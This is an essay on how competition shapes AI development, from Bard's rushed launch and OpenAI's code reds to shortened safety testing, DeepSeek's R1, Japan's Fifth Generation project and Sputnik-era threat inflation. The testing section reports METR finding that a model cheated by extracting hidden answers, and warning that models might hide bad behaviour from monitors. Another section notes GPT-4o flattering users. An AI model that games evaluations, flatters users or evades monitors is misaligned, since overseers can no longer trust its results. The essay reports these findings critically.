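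The New York Times reported in April that two of Google's reviewers had tried to stop Bard's public release because they thought it produced inaccurate and dangerous statements. Their director, Jen Gennai, removed their recommendation from the review document. She told the newspaper that reviewers were not supposed to decide whether an experiment went ahead, and that she had corrected mistaken assumptions and listed further risks. Google opened Bard to the public in the United States and Britain on 21 March, with a waiting list.

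Bard opened 111 days after ChatGPT. *Sam Altman declares ‘Code Red’ as Google’s Gemini surges* (Goldman, 2025) quotes a 2025 interview in which Pichai said that without ChatGPT, Google would probably have launched its chatbot "maybe a few months down the line". If Pichai is right, Google's code red hardly changed the date. He may be overstating how close Google was to launching, since a chief executive would not want to seem caught out. He also said that Google's chatbot still had many problems in late 2022, so the code red may have lowered the standard Bard had to meet more than it shortened the wait.

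The longer-term effect was larger. In 2023 Google merged its two main AI laboratories under Demis Hassabis, who put much more effort into language models. The rush continued to produce embarrassments, including an image generator that drew Vikings and Nazis as black people in early 2024, but by the end of 2025 OpenAI was worried about Google.

### OpenAI's code red of December 2025

Google released Gemini 3 on 18 November 2025, and it beat OpenAI's model on LM Arena, a public website where people compare answers from two models and vote for the better one. On 1 December Sam Altman sent OpenAI staff a memo declaring a code red. *Inside OpenAI's fragile lead in the AI race* (Kahn, Oreskovic and Clifford, 2025) reports that the company would concentrate on ChatGPT for eight weeks and delay other work, including advertising and shopping features. Altman also told staff that OpenAI would release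 a model the following week that had beaten Gemini 3 in internal tests.

OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December, 29 days after GPT-5.1. Hall pointed out in *Next ChatGPT upgrade imminent following ‘code red’ declaration* that the previous upgrade, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.1, had taken three months.

Axios' *OpenAI updates ChatGPT after "Code Red" scramble* (2025) reports that OpenAI executives said it would be wrong to see GPT-5.2 as a response to Gemini 3. Fidji Simo, who runs OpenAI's products, said that the company had worked on the model for many months and that the code red had helped with the release but did not explain its date. Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI aims to silence concerns it is falling behind*, adds that test customers had used the model for several weeks, which would mean that OpenAI had finished it before the code red memo. This doesn't show that OpenAI had finished it before Gemini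 3, which came out only 23 days before GPT-5.2.

The evidence that OpenAI changed GPT‑5.2's release date is stronger than the evidence that it changed the model. TechRadar's *OpenAI races Gemini 3 to the top with GPT‑5.2 drop this week* reported that the company had planned the release for later in December. *As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off* (Low, 2025) reproduces a Wall Street Journal report that executives overruled employees who wanted more time to improve the model. If both accounts are correct, OpenAI brought the release forward by at most 20 days.

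The memo probably had more effect on what people worked on. OpenAI paused Sora, its video generator, and its work on AI agents. The Journal presented the change as a victory for staff who wanted a more popular chatbot over researchers who wanted to pursue artificial general intelligence. Altman asked for "better use of user signals", meaning users' choices between two answers, and said OpenAI should top rankings like LM Arena.

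People who worked on GPT-4o, an earlier OpenAI model, told the Journal that heavy training on users' choices made early versions much more popular on LM Arena but barely improved their scores in science or reasoning. The training also helped make GPT-4o flatter its users, some of whom became delusional during long conversations with it. OpenAI said it had since limited the influence of users' choices on training. A company can therefore work harder to beat a rival on a public ranking without making its models much more capable, and may take people off research that would improve them more.

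A code red is also less exceptional than the name suggests. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Has Declared ‘Code Red’ Multiple Times, Executive Says* (2025) reports that OpenAI had declared earlier ones over DeepSeek and Anthropic's Claude, and that its research chief, Mark Chen, described them as a way to focus staff on one topic. Altman compares new competitors to a pandemic that a company must fight early. In this case, Windows Central's *Gemini 3 launch had less of an impact on ChatGPT* reports, he soon said that Gemini 3 had hurt ChatGPT less than he had feared.

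Both code reds followed products that anyone could use, and both companies could measure the threat in customer numbers. Rumours seem to cause smaller adjustments. The Verge (2025) reported that OpenAI's planned release dates often move because of technical problems, server shortages, or rivals' announcements and leaks, but a change of a few days leaves little evidence.

### Hiring a rival's staff, or leaving the field

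Hiring a rival's researchers gives a developer access to unpublished knowledge, including which experiments failed. By December 2025, dozens of leading OpenAI researchers had left for Meta's new laboratory or for Thinking Machines, a company started by OpenAI's former technology chief, Mira Murati. In June 2025, Altman said that Meta was offering some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. New recruits may also know whether a rumour about their old employer is true, although confidentiality agreements should prevent them from sharing it.

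Hiring a rival's researchers can speed up the company that gains them and slow down the one that loses them, so the effect on the whole field is unclear. Methods spread faster, but researchers who move have to learn new systems, and their old teams have to replace people who knew how the existing systems worked.

Few developers have left the race, and the timing of their exits rarely fits the simple explanation that a rival's success discouraged them. Kai-Fu Lee, who founded the Chinese company 01.AI, said in early January 2025 that it would stop training the very largest models because he thought only big technology companies could afford to. Two weeks later, DeepSeek released R1, the model that preceded the fall in Nvidia's share price. By March, 01.AI was selling services built on DeepSeek's models. R1 came too late to cause Lee's decision, but it made leaving the race easier because 01.AI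 could download a rival's model and still have something to sell. Moonshot AI faced the same competition but kept training its own models, and by July 2026 it was close to the American leaders.

### How long outsiders get to test a model

Before release, developers test their models and give some to outside evaluators. A company in a hurry can shorten this testing without users noticing.

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut testing from months to days. *Need Longer AI Testing Time* (Goldbach, 2025) reproduces the article, which drew on eight people who knew OpenAI's procedures. Some testers had less than a week with the o3 model, compared with six months for GPT-4. One tester said that people had found some of GPT-4's dangerous abilities only two months into testing. The sources blamed competition from Meta, Google, xAI and others.

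The article also reported that OpenAI had promised to build customised versions of its models to test whether someone could adapt one to, for example, make a virus spread more easily, but had done so only with an older, less capable model. OpenAI also ran some safety tests on near-final versions of its models and then released updated ones.

OpenAI replied that automated tests had made its work more efficient, that there was no agreed recipe for customised versions, and that the near-final models were "basically identical" to the released ones. It also said it tested thoroughly for catastrophic risks. Efficiency and competition could both have shortened the tests, and a company can automate faster because it wants to release sooner.

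*Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by the blogger miclchen, collects the access times that developers and evaluators have published. An AI model did most of the research, and miclchen checked parts of it. The evaluators include METR (a non-profit that measures what AI models can do on their own), the UK's AI Security Institute, and SecureBio (which specialises in biological risks).

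| Model | Release | Evaluator | Time with the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | Several testers | Six months, according to the Financial Times |
| o1-preview | September 2024 | METR | 6 days |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| o3 | April 2025 | METR | 15 days (OpenAI) or three weeks (METR) |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | Three weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | UK institute | 8 days |
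| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | UK institute | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |

The large drop came before September 2024, so neither R1 nor Gemini 3 can explain it. OpenAI's testing times then rose and fell without an obvious trend, and METR had longer with o3 than readers of the Financial Times article might expect. The rows aren't strictly comparable, because evaluators run different tests and many developers don't publish these figures. Companies also release models far more often than in 2023. A short test of a small update may be reasonable, but several small updates can add up to a large change that nobody has tested for long.

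Even so, three working days is much shorter than the minimum of 20 business days considered appropriate for most such evaluations under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Apollo Research, which tests whether models deceive people, declined to give a formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 because developing the experiments would have taken a significant amount of time. Anthropic was under competitive pressure too, but these records don't link the short window to a particular rival's release.

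#### Testing in 2026

The number of days a developer spends on safety testing is becoming a poorer measure of how much testing it does. OpenAI said it tested GPT-5.6's safeguards more intensively than those of any earlier release, and used more than 700,000 hours of chip time to search automatically for ways around them, which 10,000 chips could complete in about three days.

The outside evaluation of the same generation shows why more days may not be enough. METR (2026) tried to estimate how long a task GPT-5.6 Sol could complete half the time, measured by the time a skilled person would need. The model cheated so often, for example by extracting hidden answers, that the estimate ranged from about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure to more than 270 hours if it counted as success. METR considered none of its figures a robust measurement. It judged from other evidence that the model could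 not fully automate AI research.

METR also warned that future models might learn to hide bad behaviour from monitors, and that evaluators couldn't rule this out without deep access to a company's internal systems. METR worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI had the right to review its report. METR said the review did not change its conclusions, but told readers not to treat the work as formal oversight.

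Competition is no longer the only thing that determines release dates. According to The Information, OpenAI first gave GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners because the US government had asked it to. Altman told staff that this was the fastest way to a wide release. *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) reports that in September both OpenAI and Anthropic were expanding their work with outside evaluators, despite doubts about the evaluators' independence and the state of their science.

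Developers can use a new model internally before safety testing is finished. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes a legal minimum wait, starting at 10 days and perhaps rising to 90, before a company may use a substantially more capable model for anything but safety tests. A rule that bound every developer would remove the advantage of skipping the wait. In a survey of 272 experts, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), competition between developers tied with dangerous capabilities as the most severe of 24 AI risks. The survey records expert opinion and doesn't measure how much testing any company has cut.

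### From o1 to R1 in 130 days

A rival's success can also make the work itself easier. News that something can be done, known as an existence proof, helps other developers even when the method stays secret.

Suppose a laboratory has five methods to try, each taking three months to test, and knows that exactly one of them works. Testing them one at a time will take nine months on average, but only three if the laboratory learns which one works. If it had instead thought there was only a small chance that any of the five worked, it might never have started. In that case, simply learning that a rival had succeeded would help it more than a hint about the method.

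When OpenAI released o1-preview on 12 September 2024, it published charts from which rivals could see that the model improved with more reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and with more time to work on each problem. It also published a few complete examples of the model's step-by-step reasoning. It otherwise hid this reasoning from ordinary users, partly for competitive reasons, and did not release the training method or data.

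DeepSeek previewed its own reasoning model on 20 November 2024, 69 days after the release of OpenAI's o1-preview, and released R1 on 20 January 2025, after 130 days. The work behind R1 had begun before o1-preview came out. DeepSeek had published the training algorithm seven months earlier, in a February 2024 paper on mathematical problems. R1 also needed a strong general model to start from, which DeepSeek had been developing separately.

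The algorithm, group relative policy optimisation, is fairly simple. The model writes a batch of answers to a problem, and software gives each a reward, such as 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Each answer then gets a score:

(its reward − the batch's average reward) / the batch's standard deviation.

If 4 of 16 answers are right, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. The right answers score about +1.7 and the wrong ones about −0.6. Training then makes the steps in the right answers more likely and those in the wrong ones less likely. In DeepSeek's January 2025 paper, this process raised an experimental model's accuracy on a difficult mathematics competition from 15.6 to 71 percent, without any examples of human reasoning to copy.

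DeepSeek's R1 paper credits OpenAI's o1 with being the first to show the benefits of longer reasoning. So DeepSeek probably learned from o1 that an approach it was already developing deserved much more effort. Popular speculation was less useful. Many outsiders had guessed, partly from the name Q*, that OpenAI's method searched through a tree of possible steps. DeepSeek tried both tree search and rewarding individual steps, and reported that neither had worked well for it.

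DeepSeek may also have had help from OpenAI's models. OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had evidence DeepSeek had trained on their output. DeepSeek later denied doing so deliberately, but acknowledged that the web pages in its training data might contain such output. OpenAI hid most of o1's reasoning from users, so DeepSeek could not simply have copied it, but copied answers could still have improved the model DeepSeek started from.

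Other developers moved just as quickly. Alibaba released a preview of a reasoning model in November 2024, and Google released one in December. Moonshot AI published Kimi k1.5 on the same day as R1, and it too relied on reinforcement learning without tree search. These releases were probably partly a response to o1 and partly a result of where the field was already heading. No rival released a comparable model for almost ten months after the Q* rumour, whereas several did within about four months of o1-preview. The comparison is somewhat unfair because OpenAI was still developing the system itself during those ten months. But a working product with published charts gave rivals much more to aim at than the name of a secret project did.

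### Promising a product before it exists

Computer companies have long announced products well before they can sell them, and Bard was an example. When such a product is late or never appears, people call it vaporware.

In *Installed Base and Compatibility* (1986), the economists Joseph Farrell and Garth Saloner explained how an early announcement can decide which technology survives when products become more useful as more people have them. Suppose a better product is a year away, and 60 customers will choose this year and 40 next year. If all 60 buy the existing product, the other 40 may buy it too for compatibility, and the better one fails. If an announcement persuades 35 of the 60 to wait, 75 customers will be available when the new product arrives. Farrell and Saloner showed that such an announcement can also leave customers worse off overall, because owners of the old product lose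 the benefits of a growing group of users.

The effect is probably weaker for AI models, since many business customers can switch between them by changing a few lines of code. A promise matters more to a customer about to sign a long contract or rebuild its systems around one company's tools.

In *Truth or Consequences* (2001), Barry Bayus, Sanjay Jain and Ambar Rao used game theory to study when a company would deliberately announce a release date it could not meet. They found evidence from the software industry consistent with some companies doing this to keep competitors out.

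Some invented figures show why credibility matters so much. A rival must spend 30 to develop a product, which will earn it 60 if it has the market to itself and 20 if the announced product arrives on time. If the rival gives the announcement a probability q of being true, it can expect

60(1 − q) + 20q − 30 = 30 − 40q.

The rival stays out only if q is above 0.75. A company with a record of missed dates will struggle to be that convincing. Even a believable promise may lead a large AI developer to speed up instead of dropping out, since it can afford to continue. Altman's claim that OpenAI would soon beat Gemini 3 was better suited to keeping customers and reassuring staff than to making Google give up.

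On 10 November 2026, Elon Musk said that xAI's then-unreleased Grok 4.8 was "not as good" as Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, International Business Times UK reported. Companies normally announce products early to persuade customers to wait for them, but Musk's statement gave customers a reason not to wait. Rivals could believe it more readily than a boast, because xAI had little to gain from understating its own model.

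But Musk also predicted that the next model, Grok 5, would pass Opus 5.5 within two or three months, by January or February 2027. This was a conventional early announcement, and the admission about Grok 4.8 may have made it more persuasive. Customers who knew of his 2015 forecast about self-driving cars had reason to discount the prediction.

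## The 1980s: Japan's Fifth Generation project, the Western response and the collapse

Governments also announce technology years before it exists. In October 1981, at an international conference in Tokyo, Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) presented a ten-year plan to develop a new kind of computer, the Fifth Generation. Within about three years, the United States, Britain and the European Community had started their own large computing programmes. By 1992, the Japanese project had ended, the American military had cut its spending on AI, and most of the companies making specialised AI computers had failed or were about to.

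### What Japan announced

Engineers sorted computers into generations by their parts: vacuum tubes, then transistors, then integrated circuits, then chips that held an entire processor. MITI wanted the fifth generation to differ in what it could do, drawing conclusions from stored knowledge where earlier computers mainly calculated. The planners hoped it would also hold conversations, translate languages and interpret pictures.

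Work began in 1982 at a new institute called ICOT. *Broken Promises & Empty Threats* (Garvey, 2018) puts the budget at $500 million over ten years, though some accounts give $850 million. The staff was small at first. John McCarthy, a founder of AI research who had visited ICOT, wrote in his *Review of Feigenbaum and McCorduck* (1983) that its director, Kazuhiro Fuchi, had borrowed about forty engineers and computer scientists, all under 35, from Japanese computer companies for three years each.

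ICOT based its work on logic programming. In a logic programming language such as Prolog, the programmer writes facts and rules instead of the steps the computer should take, and the computer looks for a chain of them that answers a question. Given the facts that Anna is Ben's mother and Ben is Carl's father, and the rule that a parent's parent is a grandparent, it can work out that Anna is Carl's grandparent. With thousands of rules, the search becomes slow because most chains don't lead to an answer. ICOT therefore planned parallel machines, whose many processors could try different chains at the same time.

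McCarthy thought building the parallel machines was straightforward engineering and would almost certainly work. He was much less hopeful about making them intelligent, which would require common sense, his own research subject. When he asked who at ICOT was working on that, the answer was "no-one". He wrote that common sense needed scientific discoveries that nobody could schedule.

The Fifth Generation project was public, unlike Q*. ICOT held open conferences and published a journal, both in English, and welcomed foreign scientists. Garvey adds that it had no plans to make commercial products. Anyone who doubted a report about the project could go and look. People disagreed about how much it would achieve and what that would mean for other countries.

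### How the project became a threat

Edward Feigenbaum of Stanford University did the most to alarm Americans about the Fifth Generation project. He was the leading advocate of expert systems, programs that imitate specialists' judgement by applying rules collected from them. MITI had consulted him while planning the project, which drew loosely on his work. In Tokyo he praised the plan in a keynote speech and called for more international collaboration. According to Garvey, he then went home and toured American computer science departments at his own expense to warn them about it.

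In 1983 Feigenbaum and the science writer Pamela McCorduck took the warning to a wider public in *The Fifth Generation*. In Garvey's summary, they argued that knowledge was replacing raw materials as the main source of wealth. Japan had few raw materials, so it had to dominate the computer industry, and a national AI project could only be an attempt to do that. They warned that the United States might become "the first great postindustrial agrarian society". They called for a large American project and said that national defence depended on it.

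The last step of the argument is the weakest. Japan may have needed to dominate computing, but forty borrowed researchers without a product plan were poor evidence that it was about to do so. McCarthy agreed that this kind of computing would become more important, but complained that "apocalyptic language" in the wider debate suggested only one country's computer industry could survive. Joseph Weizenbaum, another AI researcher, pointed out that American scientists had claimed in 1958 to be close to the same goals.

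Garvey thinks Feigenbaum turned to threats because promises no longer worked. American researchers had promised too much in the 1960s and lost much of their funding. This would make the book a case of threat inflation, overstating a rival's strength, by mistake or on purpose, in a way that wins support for spending. Feigenbaum stood to gain. DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, had long funded his work, and he had co-founded two expert-system companies, Teknowledge and IntelliCorp, that later won contracts under DARPA's new programme. He may still have believed what he wrote, since Japan had overtaken the United States in memory chips within a decade and its success in cars and consumer electronics was recent and obvious.

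### The Western programmes

Garvey's *“AI for Social Good” and the First AI Arms Race* (2020) describes what followed as a global arms race that lasted more than a decade. Roland and Shiman's *Strategic Computing* (2002) is the most detailed history of the American side and draws on interviews with many of the officials and researchers involved.

| Programme | Who paid | Dates | Money |
|---|---|---|---|
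| Fifth Generation | Japanese government | 1982–1992 | $500 million planned, or $850 million in some accounts |
| MCC | American companies | Opened in 1983 | $300 million in its first eight years |
| Strategic Computing | DARPA | 1983–1993 | $1 billion |
| Alvey | British government and industry | 1984–1990 | £350 million, or about $500 million |
| ESPRIT | European Community and industry | From 1984 | $1.5 billion over five years |

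The Western programmes together cost roughly four to seven times as much as the Japanese one, depending on which figure for Japan is right. The comparison is loose because much of the Western money went to chips and other work outside AI.

The Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation (MCC) has the clearest link to Japan. When Michael Dertouzos, who ran the computer science laboratory at MIT, learned of the Japanese plan, he wrote to the presidents of American computer companies. Partly in response, William Norris of Control Data invited eightein industry leaders to a meeting in Florida early in 1982. They set up MCC as a shared research company, which opened in September 1983 with nineteen members. Each member paid a joining fee, at first $150,000 and later $1 million, and then paid for the projects it wanted. For three years, only the companies that had funded a project could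 use its patents. In 1984, Congress reduced the damages that such ventures might have to pay under competition law.

British officials, academics and businesspeople attended the Tokyo conference to explore working with Japan. Britain instead set up the Alvey programme, which restored money for AI research after a decade of cuts.

Garvey says that the large American budget inspired the even larger ESPRIT, the European Strategic Programme on Research in Information Technology. But a pilot phase of ESPRIT was already running when DARPA published its plan in October 1983, so the American budget can't have been the original reason for the programme. The American plan may have made ESPRIT's full budget easier to defend. Once several governments were spending, each could justify its own spending by pointing to the others, regardless of what ICOT was doing.

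### Was Japan the cause or the sales argument?

The ambitions behind Strategic Computing predated the Tokyo conference. Robert Kahn had taken over DARPA's computing office in 1979 on condition that its budget would grow, and by 1982 the budget had reached $82 million. He believed that chips, parallel computers and AI were all ready for rapid progress, and that universities had more good projects than money. Roland and Shiman call it a coincidence that he proposed a major new programme to DARPA's director, Robert Cooper, just as Japan was announcing its own.

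The main argument for the program changed twice in thirteen months, while its proposed cost hardly changed. In September 1982 Kahn asked for between $648 million and $730 million over six years, arguing mainly that Japan planned to spend five times as much as the United States on general-purpose AI. In the draft of May 1983, the Soviet Union had replaced Japan as the main rival. DARPA's *Strategic Computing* (1983), the final version published that October, opens with problems on the battlefield. One example is a radar that was tracking four aircraft flying together. When they split up in four directions, it kept aiming at the point between them until it had lost them all, and engineers needed several days to correct the software. The plan put the cost of the first five years at about $600 million.

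But Congress cared a great deal about Japan. In April 1983 Anthony Battista, a senior staff member of the House Armed Services Committee, told Cooper that DARPA seemed indifferent to the Japanese threat. Cooper was asking for $50 million for the first year, and Battista recommended "substantially" more. Feigenbaum told another House committee that reasoning machines were inevitable, and suggested DARPA as one agency that could respond.

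Cooper and Kahn had visited Japan and concluded that the Japanese were far behind and on the wrong technical path, but they still presented Japan as a threat. "We trundled out the Japanese as the arch-enemies", Cooper later told Roland and Shiman, adding that he did so "unabashedly". He said he had even gone to Japan to collect material for the argument. President Reagan signed the funding into law on 8 December 1983.

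Cooper's account should be treated with some caution, because he gave it years later, when the Japanese project's shortcomings were well known. Garvey argues that many Americans then falsely claimed they had never been worried. McCarthy's review shows that at least one expert did have serious doubts in 1983. But others at the top were worried about the Fifth Generation, particularly Richard DeLauer, Cooper's superior at the Pentagon.

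DARPA would therefore probably have asked for more money even without the Japanese project, and may well have received some, since Reagan was rapidly increasing the defence budget. Alarm about Japan more likely affected how much Congress approved and how quickly. Roland and Shiman judge that the argument about Japan did the most to sell the programme to Congress, although it was the one Kahn and Cooper believed least. An American paper from about 1984, in a file that the Nautilus Institute (2012) posted online, says the Japanese "may have done a great service" by drawing attention to computing.

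### Promises with dates attached

Kahn wanted to fund promising research and see what came of it. He compared demanding specific results to asking the explorers Lewis and Clark to describe in advance what they would find. Cooper thought Congress would pay only for things it could picture. Good Science Project's *The Autonomous Land Vehicle, Pilot's Associate, and Battle Management* attributes much of Cooper's success to his willingness to name such things.

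DARPA promised a vehicle that could drive itself, a computerised assistant for fighter pilots and a system to help naval commanders manage a battle. The vehicle was to cross 50 kilometres of open country at up to 60 kilometres an hour, choosing its own route and avoiding obstacles. DARPA estimated that this would take an expert system with about 6,500 rules, applied at 7,000 a second. Expert systems of the time had about 2,000 rules and applied 50 to 100 a second. To see where it was going, the vehicle would also need a computer at least 250 times as fast as those then in use, and small enough to carry.

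Van Lente described this process, in which a general promise becomes a set of specific requirements. The requirements brought in funding, but they also gave Congress and DARPA's later managers a way to tell that the programme was failing. Frederick Brooks, who had led the software work on one of IBM's most important computers, dissented from a generally favourable Pentagon review in December 1984. He doubted that AI was ready and feared "wasting a generation of our brightest young scientists" on problems that were too hard or too artificial.

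### The warning of 1984

*The Dark Ages of AI* (McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues, 1985) is the transcript of a discussion about the danger of a collapse, held at the 1984 meeting of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence. Drew McDermott of Yale University described a worst case five years ahead in which Strategic Computing collapses when its vehicles "fail to roll", the Fifth Generation goes nowhere, every start-up fails, and nobody can get money for anything connected with AI. Researchers hurriedly rename their projects. Some people were already calling this an "AI winter", by analogy with nuclear winter. McDermott thought even a milder version was unlikely, but he wanted researchers to restrain their claims.

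His Yale colleague Roger Schank explained how disappointment might spread. Large companies were setting up AI groups, but there were too few trained people, and some recruits had done little more than read a book on the subject. The groups would produce less than their companies expected. The companies' presidents would then complain to people at the level of the Secretary of Defense, and the government would lose interest too. Schank called the press "completely and utterly irrelevant", although in a popular retelling pessimism spreads from researchers to the press and then to funders.

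Schank also said that someone from DARPA had told him the agency had more research money than researchers to spend it on. DARPA couldn't quickly produce more researchers, especially while companies were offering high salaries to people who would develop products. Ron Ohlander, who spoke for DARPA on the panel, was calmer. He thought the officials in charge were level-headed and that government funding, once started, would probably continue for some time.

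### Expert systems and Lisp machines

The companies had some reason to be excited. The computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation used an expert system called XCON to check that the parts in each customer's order would work together. By one estimate it saved the company $40 million over six years. By 1985 businesses worldwide were spending more than $1 billion on AI, most of it on their own AI departments.

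Keeping these systems up to date was harder than building them. XCON's rules were correct only for the parts that Digital was selling, so new products required new rules. A new rule could also conflict with an old one. A system with 2,000 rules has about 2 million pairs of rules, and one with 20,000 has about 200 million. Most pairs never interact, but somebody has to find those that do. Expert systems also couldn't learn from their mistakes, and they could give absurd answers to questions that their authors had not foreseen. By the early 1990s even XCON had become too expensive to maintain.

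The hardware business collapsed sooner, for a different reason. American AI researchers mostly wrote their programs in Lisp, a language McCarthy had invented, and companies such as Symbolics and LISP Machines Inc. sold expensive computers designed to run it. By 1987 ordinary workstations from companies such as Sun Microsystems could run Lisp at least as well and cost less. The market for Lisp machines, worth about half a billion dollars, largely disappeared within a year.

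This was a failure of the specialised machines rather than their software, which customers could move to a cheaper computer. But investors who had put money into AI through these companies still lost it. Outsiders could easily take the failures as proof that AI itself didn't work.

### The cuts at DARPA and the end in Japan

Jack Schwartz took charge of DARPA's computing office in November 1987. He dismissed expert systems as "clever programming". He wanted DARPA to support technologies that were ready to advance, and he didn't think AI was the next one. He cut AI funding heavily, and in 1988 Strategic Computing stopped new spending on AI.

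Disappointment was only one cause. Roland and Shiman report that a deficit-reduction law had already disrupted the programme in 1985, when it ended Reagan's defence build-up. DARPA dropped the goal of machine intelligence but continued its work on fast parallel computers under the name "high performance computing", so Strategic Computing still spent its billion dollars.

The Fifth Generation project ended in June 1992. As McCarthy had expected, ICOT had built parallel machines, and it had also developed KL1, a programming language for them. It had not built a computer that could hold a conversation or reason as people do. As with the Lisp machines, few people wanted ICOT's specialised computers because ordinary ones had improved so quickly.

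McDermott's worst case was too pessimistic about 1989, when the Japanese project still had three years to run and DARPA was still paying for some AI. His scenario was closer to the truth by the early 1990s. Most of the Lisp companies had failed, the self-driving vehicle and the pilot's assistant had not reached the armed forces, and many researchers later avoided the term "artificial intelligence".

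Garvey complains that Americans called the Fifth Generation a failure without judging their own programmes by the same standard. In 1985, one conference participant had already declared Strategic Computing a success because "We've got the money". Roland and Shiman do apply that standard in their history of Strategic Computing. They conclude that it never achieved machine intelligence, although it produced some remarkable technical successes.

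### What the money left behind

The best-known practical success was DART, a planning program that helped the American military organise transport during the Gulf War of 1990–91. DARPA later said that DART alone had repaid everything the agency had spent on AI in thirty years, though it had an obvious interest in saying so. Strategic Computing also advanced parallel computing, and ICOT advanced logic programming on parallel machines. Research on language and speech continued through the bust. *Artificial Intelligence*, a 1994 article in the programmers' magazine Dr. Dobb's, reported promising results from a program that helped children learn to read, and good automatic translation of restricted texts such as company manuals.

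Almost everyone abandoned the specialised machines, and companies dropped many of their expert systems. *ARPA and SCI*, Gwern's review of Roland and Shiman's history, suggests that Strategic Computing had mixed results because it was too early for many of its goals.

Strategic Computing's money was added to DARPA's existing computing budget, so it didn't take funds from other computer researchers. If the alarm about Japan brought in even part of that money, AI and parallel computing were probably further along by the end of the decade than they would have been without the alarm.

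The same money spread more evenly over time would probably have achieved more, though nobody has measured how much more. Training a researcher takes years, so a budget that doubles suddenly mostly raises salaries or pays for less prepared people, as Schank described. McCarthy had warned in 1983 that the hope of quick applications was drawing too many students away from basic research, and the later cuts hit the people who had stayed. McCarthy wanted researchers to propose their own goals and compete for money, because he thought new ideas mattered more in AI than systematic work on old ones.

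Even steady funding could not have achieved the goals of 1981 by 1991. Roland and Shiman cite an estimate that the human brain performs 10^18 operations a second, while computers of the late 1970s managed about 2 × 10^7, or one fifty-billionth as many. Such estimates are very rough, but no government programme was going to close a gap that large in ten years. A steadier programme might also have spent its money on the same methods, since experts at the time favoured hand-written rules. Neural networks, which learn from examples and are now used in most AI, were only beginning to regain support in the mid-1980s.

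Much of the progress came from technology that the planners had overlooked or not made a priority. Brooks had recommended small, powerful computers, which the market was already improving. Kahn and his colleagues paid little attention to personal computers, but companies competing to sell them spent far more on research and development than Strategic Computing did. Bowen, in *Billion-buck voyage into unknown*, points out that Tim Berners-Lee developed the World Wide Web in the same years with almost no funding, and wonders what would have happened if DARPA had spent the money on networks instead of AI.

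## How governments have responded to AI news since 2016

The United States created DARPA, which paid for Strategic Computing, in response to an earlier alarm about a rival. The agency was founded as ARPA in February 1958, four months after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. Politicians and investors still use "Sputnik moment" for a shock that shows a country how far it has fallen behind, and several AI systems have been given the label since 2016. In the original case, Americans were right about the satellite itself but badly misjudged what it implied.

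### Sputnik and the missile gap

Sputnik went into orbit on 4 October 1957. Radio amateurs around the world picked up its signal, so people didn't have to rely on the Soviet government's word that it was there. But its rocket was a modified missile, designed to carry a nuclear warhead as far as the United States, and Americans didn't know how many more the Soviet Union was building.

In December 1957 the Washington Post published the main points of a secret report to President Eisenhower, which recommended about $44 billion of extra spending on missiles, defences and fallout shelters. Khrushchev's boasts about mass production made the danger seem greater. Most of the American intelligence agencies' estimates were far too high.

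| Date of estimate | Soviet long-range missiles ready to launch |
|---|---|
| December 1957 | 500 at some time between mid-1960 and mid-1962 |
| February 1960 | 140 to 200 by mid-1961 |
| September 1961 | 10 to 25 at that time |
| Actual number in 1961 | About 4 |

The agencies also disagreed with one another. In August 1960 the Air Force, which would operate most of America's long-range missiles, expected the Soviet Union to have about 200 such missiles by mid-1961, while the Army and Navy expected about 50. This looks like threat inflation, since the service with the most to gain gave the highest figure, but it isn't proof of dishonesty. American spy planes had photographed only part of the Soviet Union, and there could have been missiles in the areas they had missed.

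Eisenhower doubted that there was a missile gap, partly because of photographs taken on secret flights. Like a developer with a secret model, he couldn't explain his doubts without revealing the secret. John F. Kennedy campaigned on the missile gap in 1960 and won the presidency.

In August 1960 the United States recovered its first film from Corona, a spy satellite, and that one mission covered more Soviet territory than all the earlier spy plane flights. The early Soviet missiles needed enormous launch sites with railway connections, which would have been hard to hide. By September 1961 analysts had seen enough of the country from satellite photographs to conclude that the Soviet Union did not have hundreds of missiles. The next month Roswell Gilpatric, a senior Pentagon official, announced that the United States was well ahead.

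The alarm had already led Congress to create NASA and pass an education law worth about $1 billion within a year of Sputnik. The missile programme kept growing even after the correction, and by 1967 the United States had 1,000 Minuteman missiles. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary who had approved many of them, said that year that the country would not have needed such a large arsenal if it had known more about Soviet plans.

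The photographs therefore corrected the belief within about a year, but they did not correct the policy. Satellite photographs did more good later, when the two countries used them to check each other's compliance with their 1972 agreement on missile numbers. Revealing the truth may also have done harm in the short term, as some historians think Khrushchev sent missiles to Cuba in 1962 partly because the Americans had exposed his weakness.

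### AlphaGo and China's plan of July 2017

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's London laboratory DeepMind, beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol four games to one at Go, an ancient Chinese board game. Many experts had thought computers would need another decade to beat top players. In May 2017 AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, the world's top-ranked player, three games to none in Wuzhen, China. The Chinese authorities blocked live broadcasts of the match.

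On 20 July 2017, less than two months later, China's State Council published the New Generation AI Development Plan. Under the plan, China was to keep pace with the leading countries by 2020, make major breakthroughs by 2025 and become the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030, with a core AI industry worth more than 1 trillion yuan (about $150 billion at the time).

Kai-Fu Lee, the investor who later founded 01.AI, described AlphaGo's victories as China's Sputnik moment in his book *AI Superpowers* (2018). The New York Times reported in 2017 that two professors who had advised the Chinese government on AI thought AlphaGo's defeat of Lee Sedol had made a deep impression on politicians.

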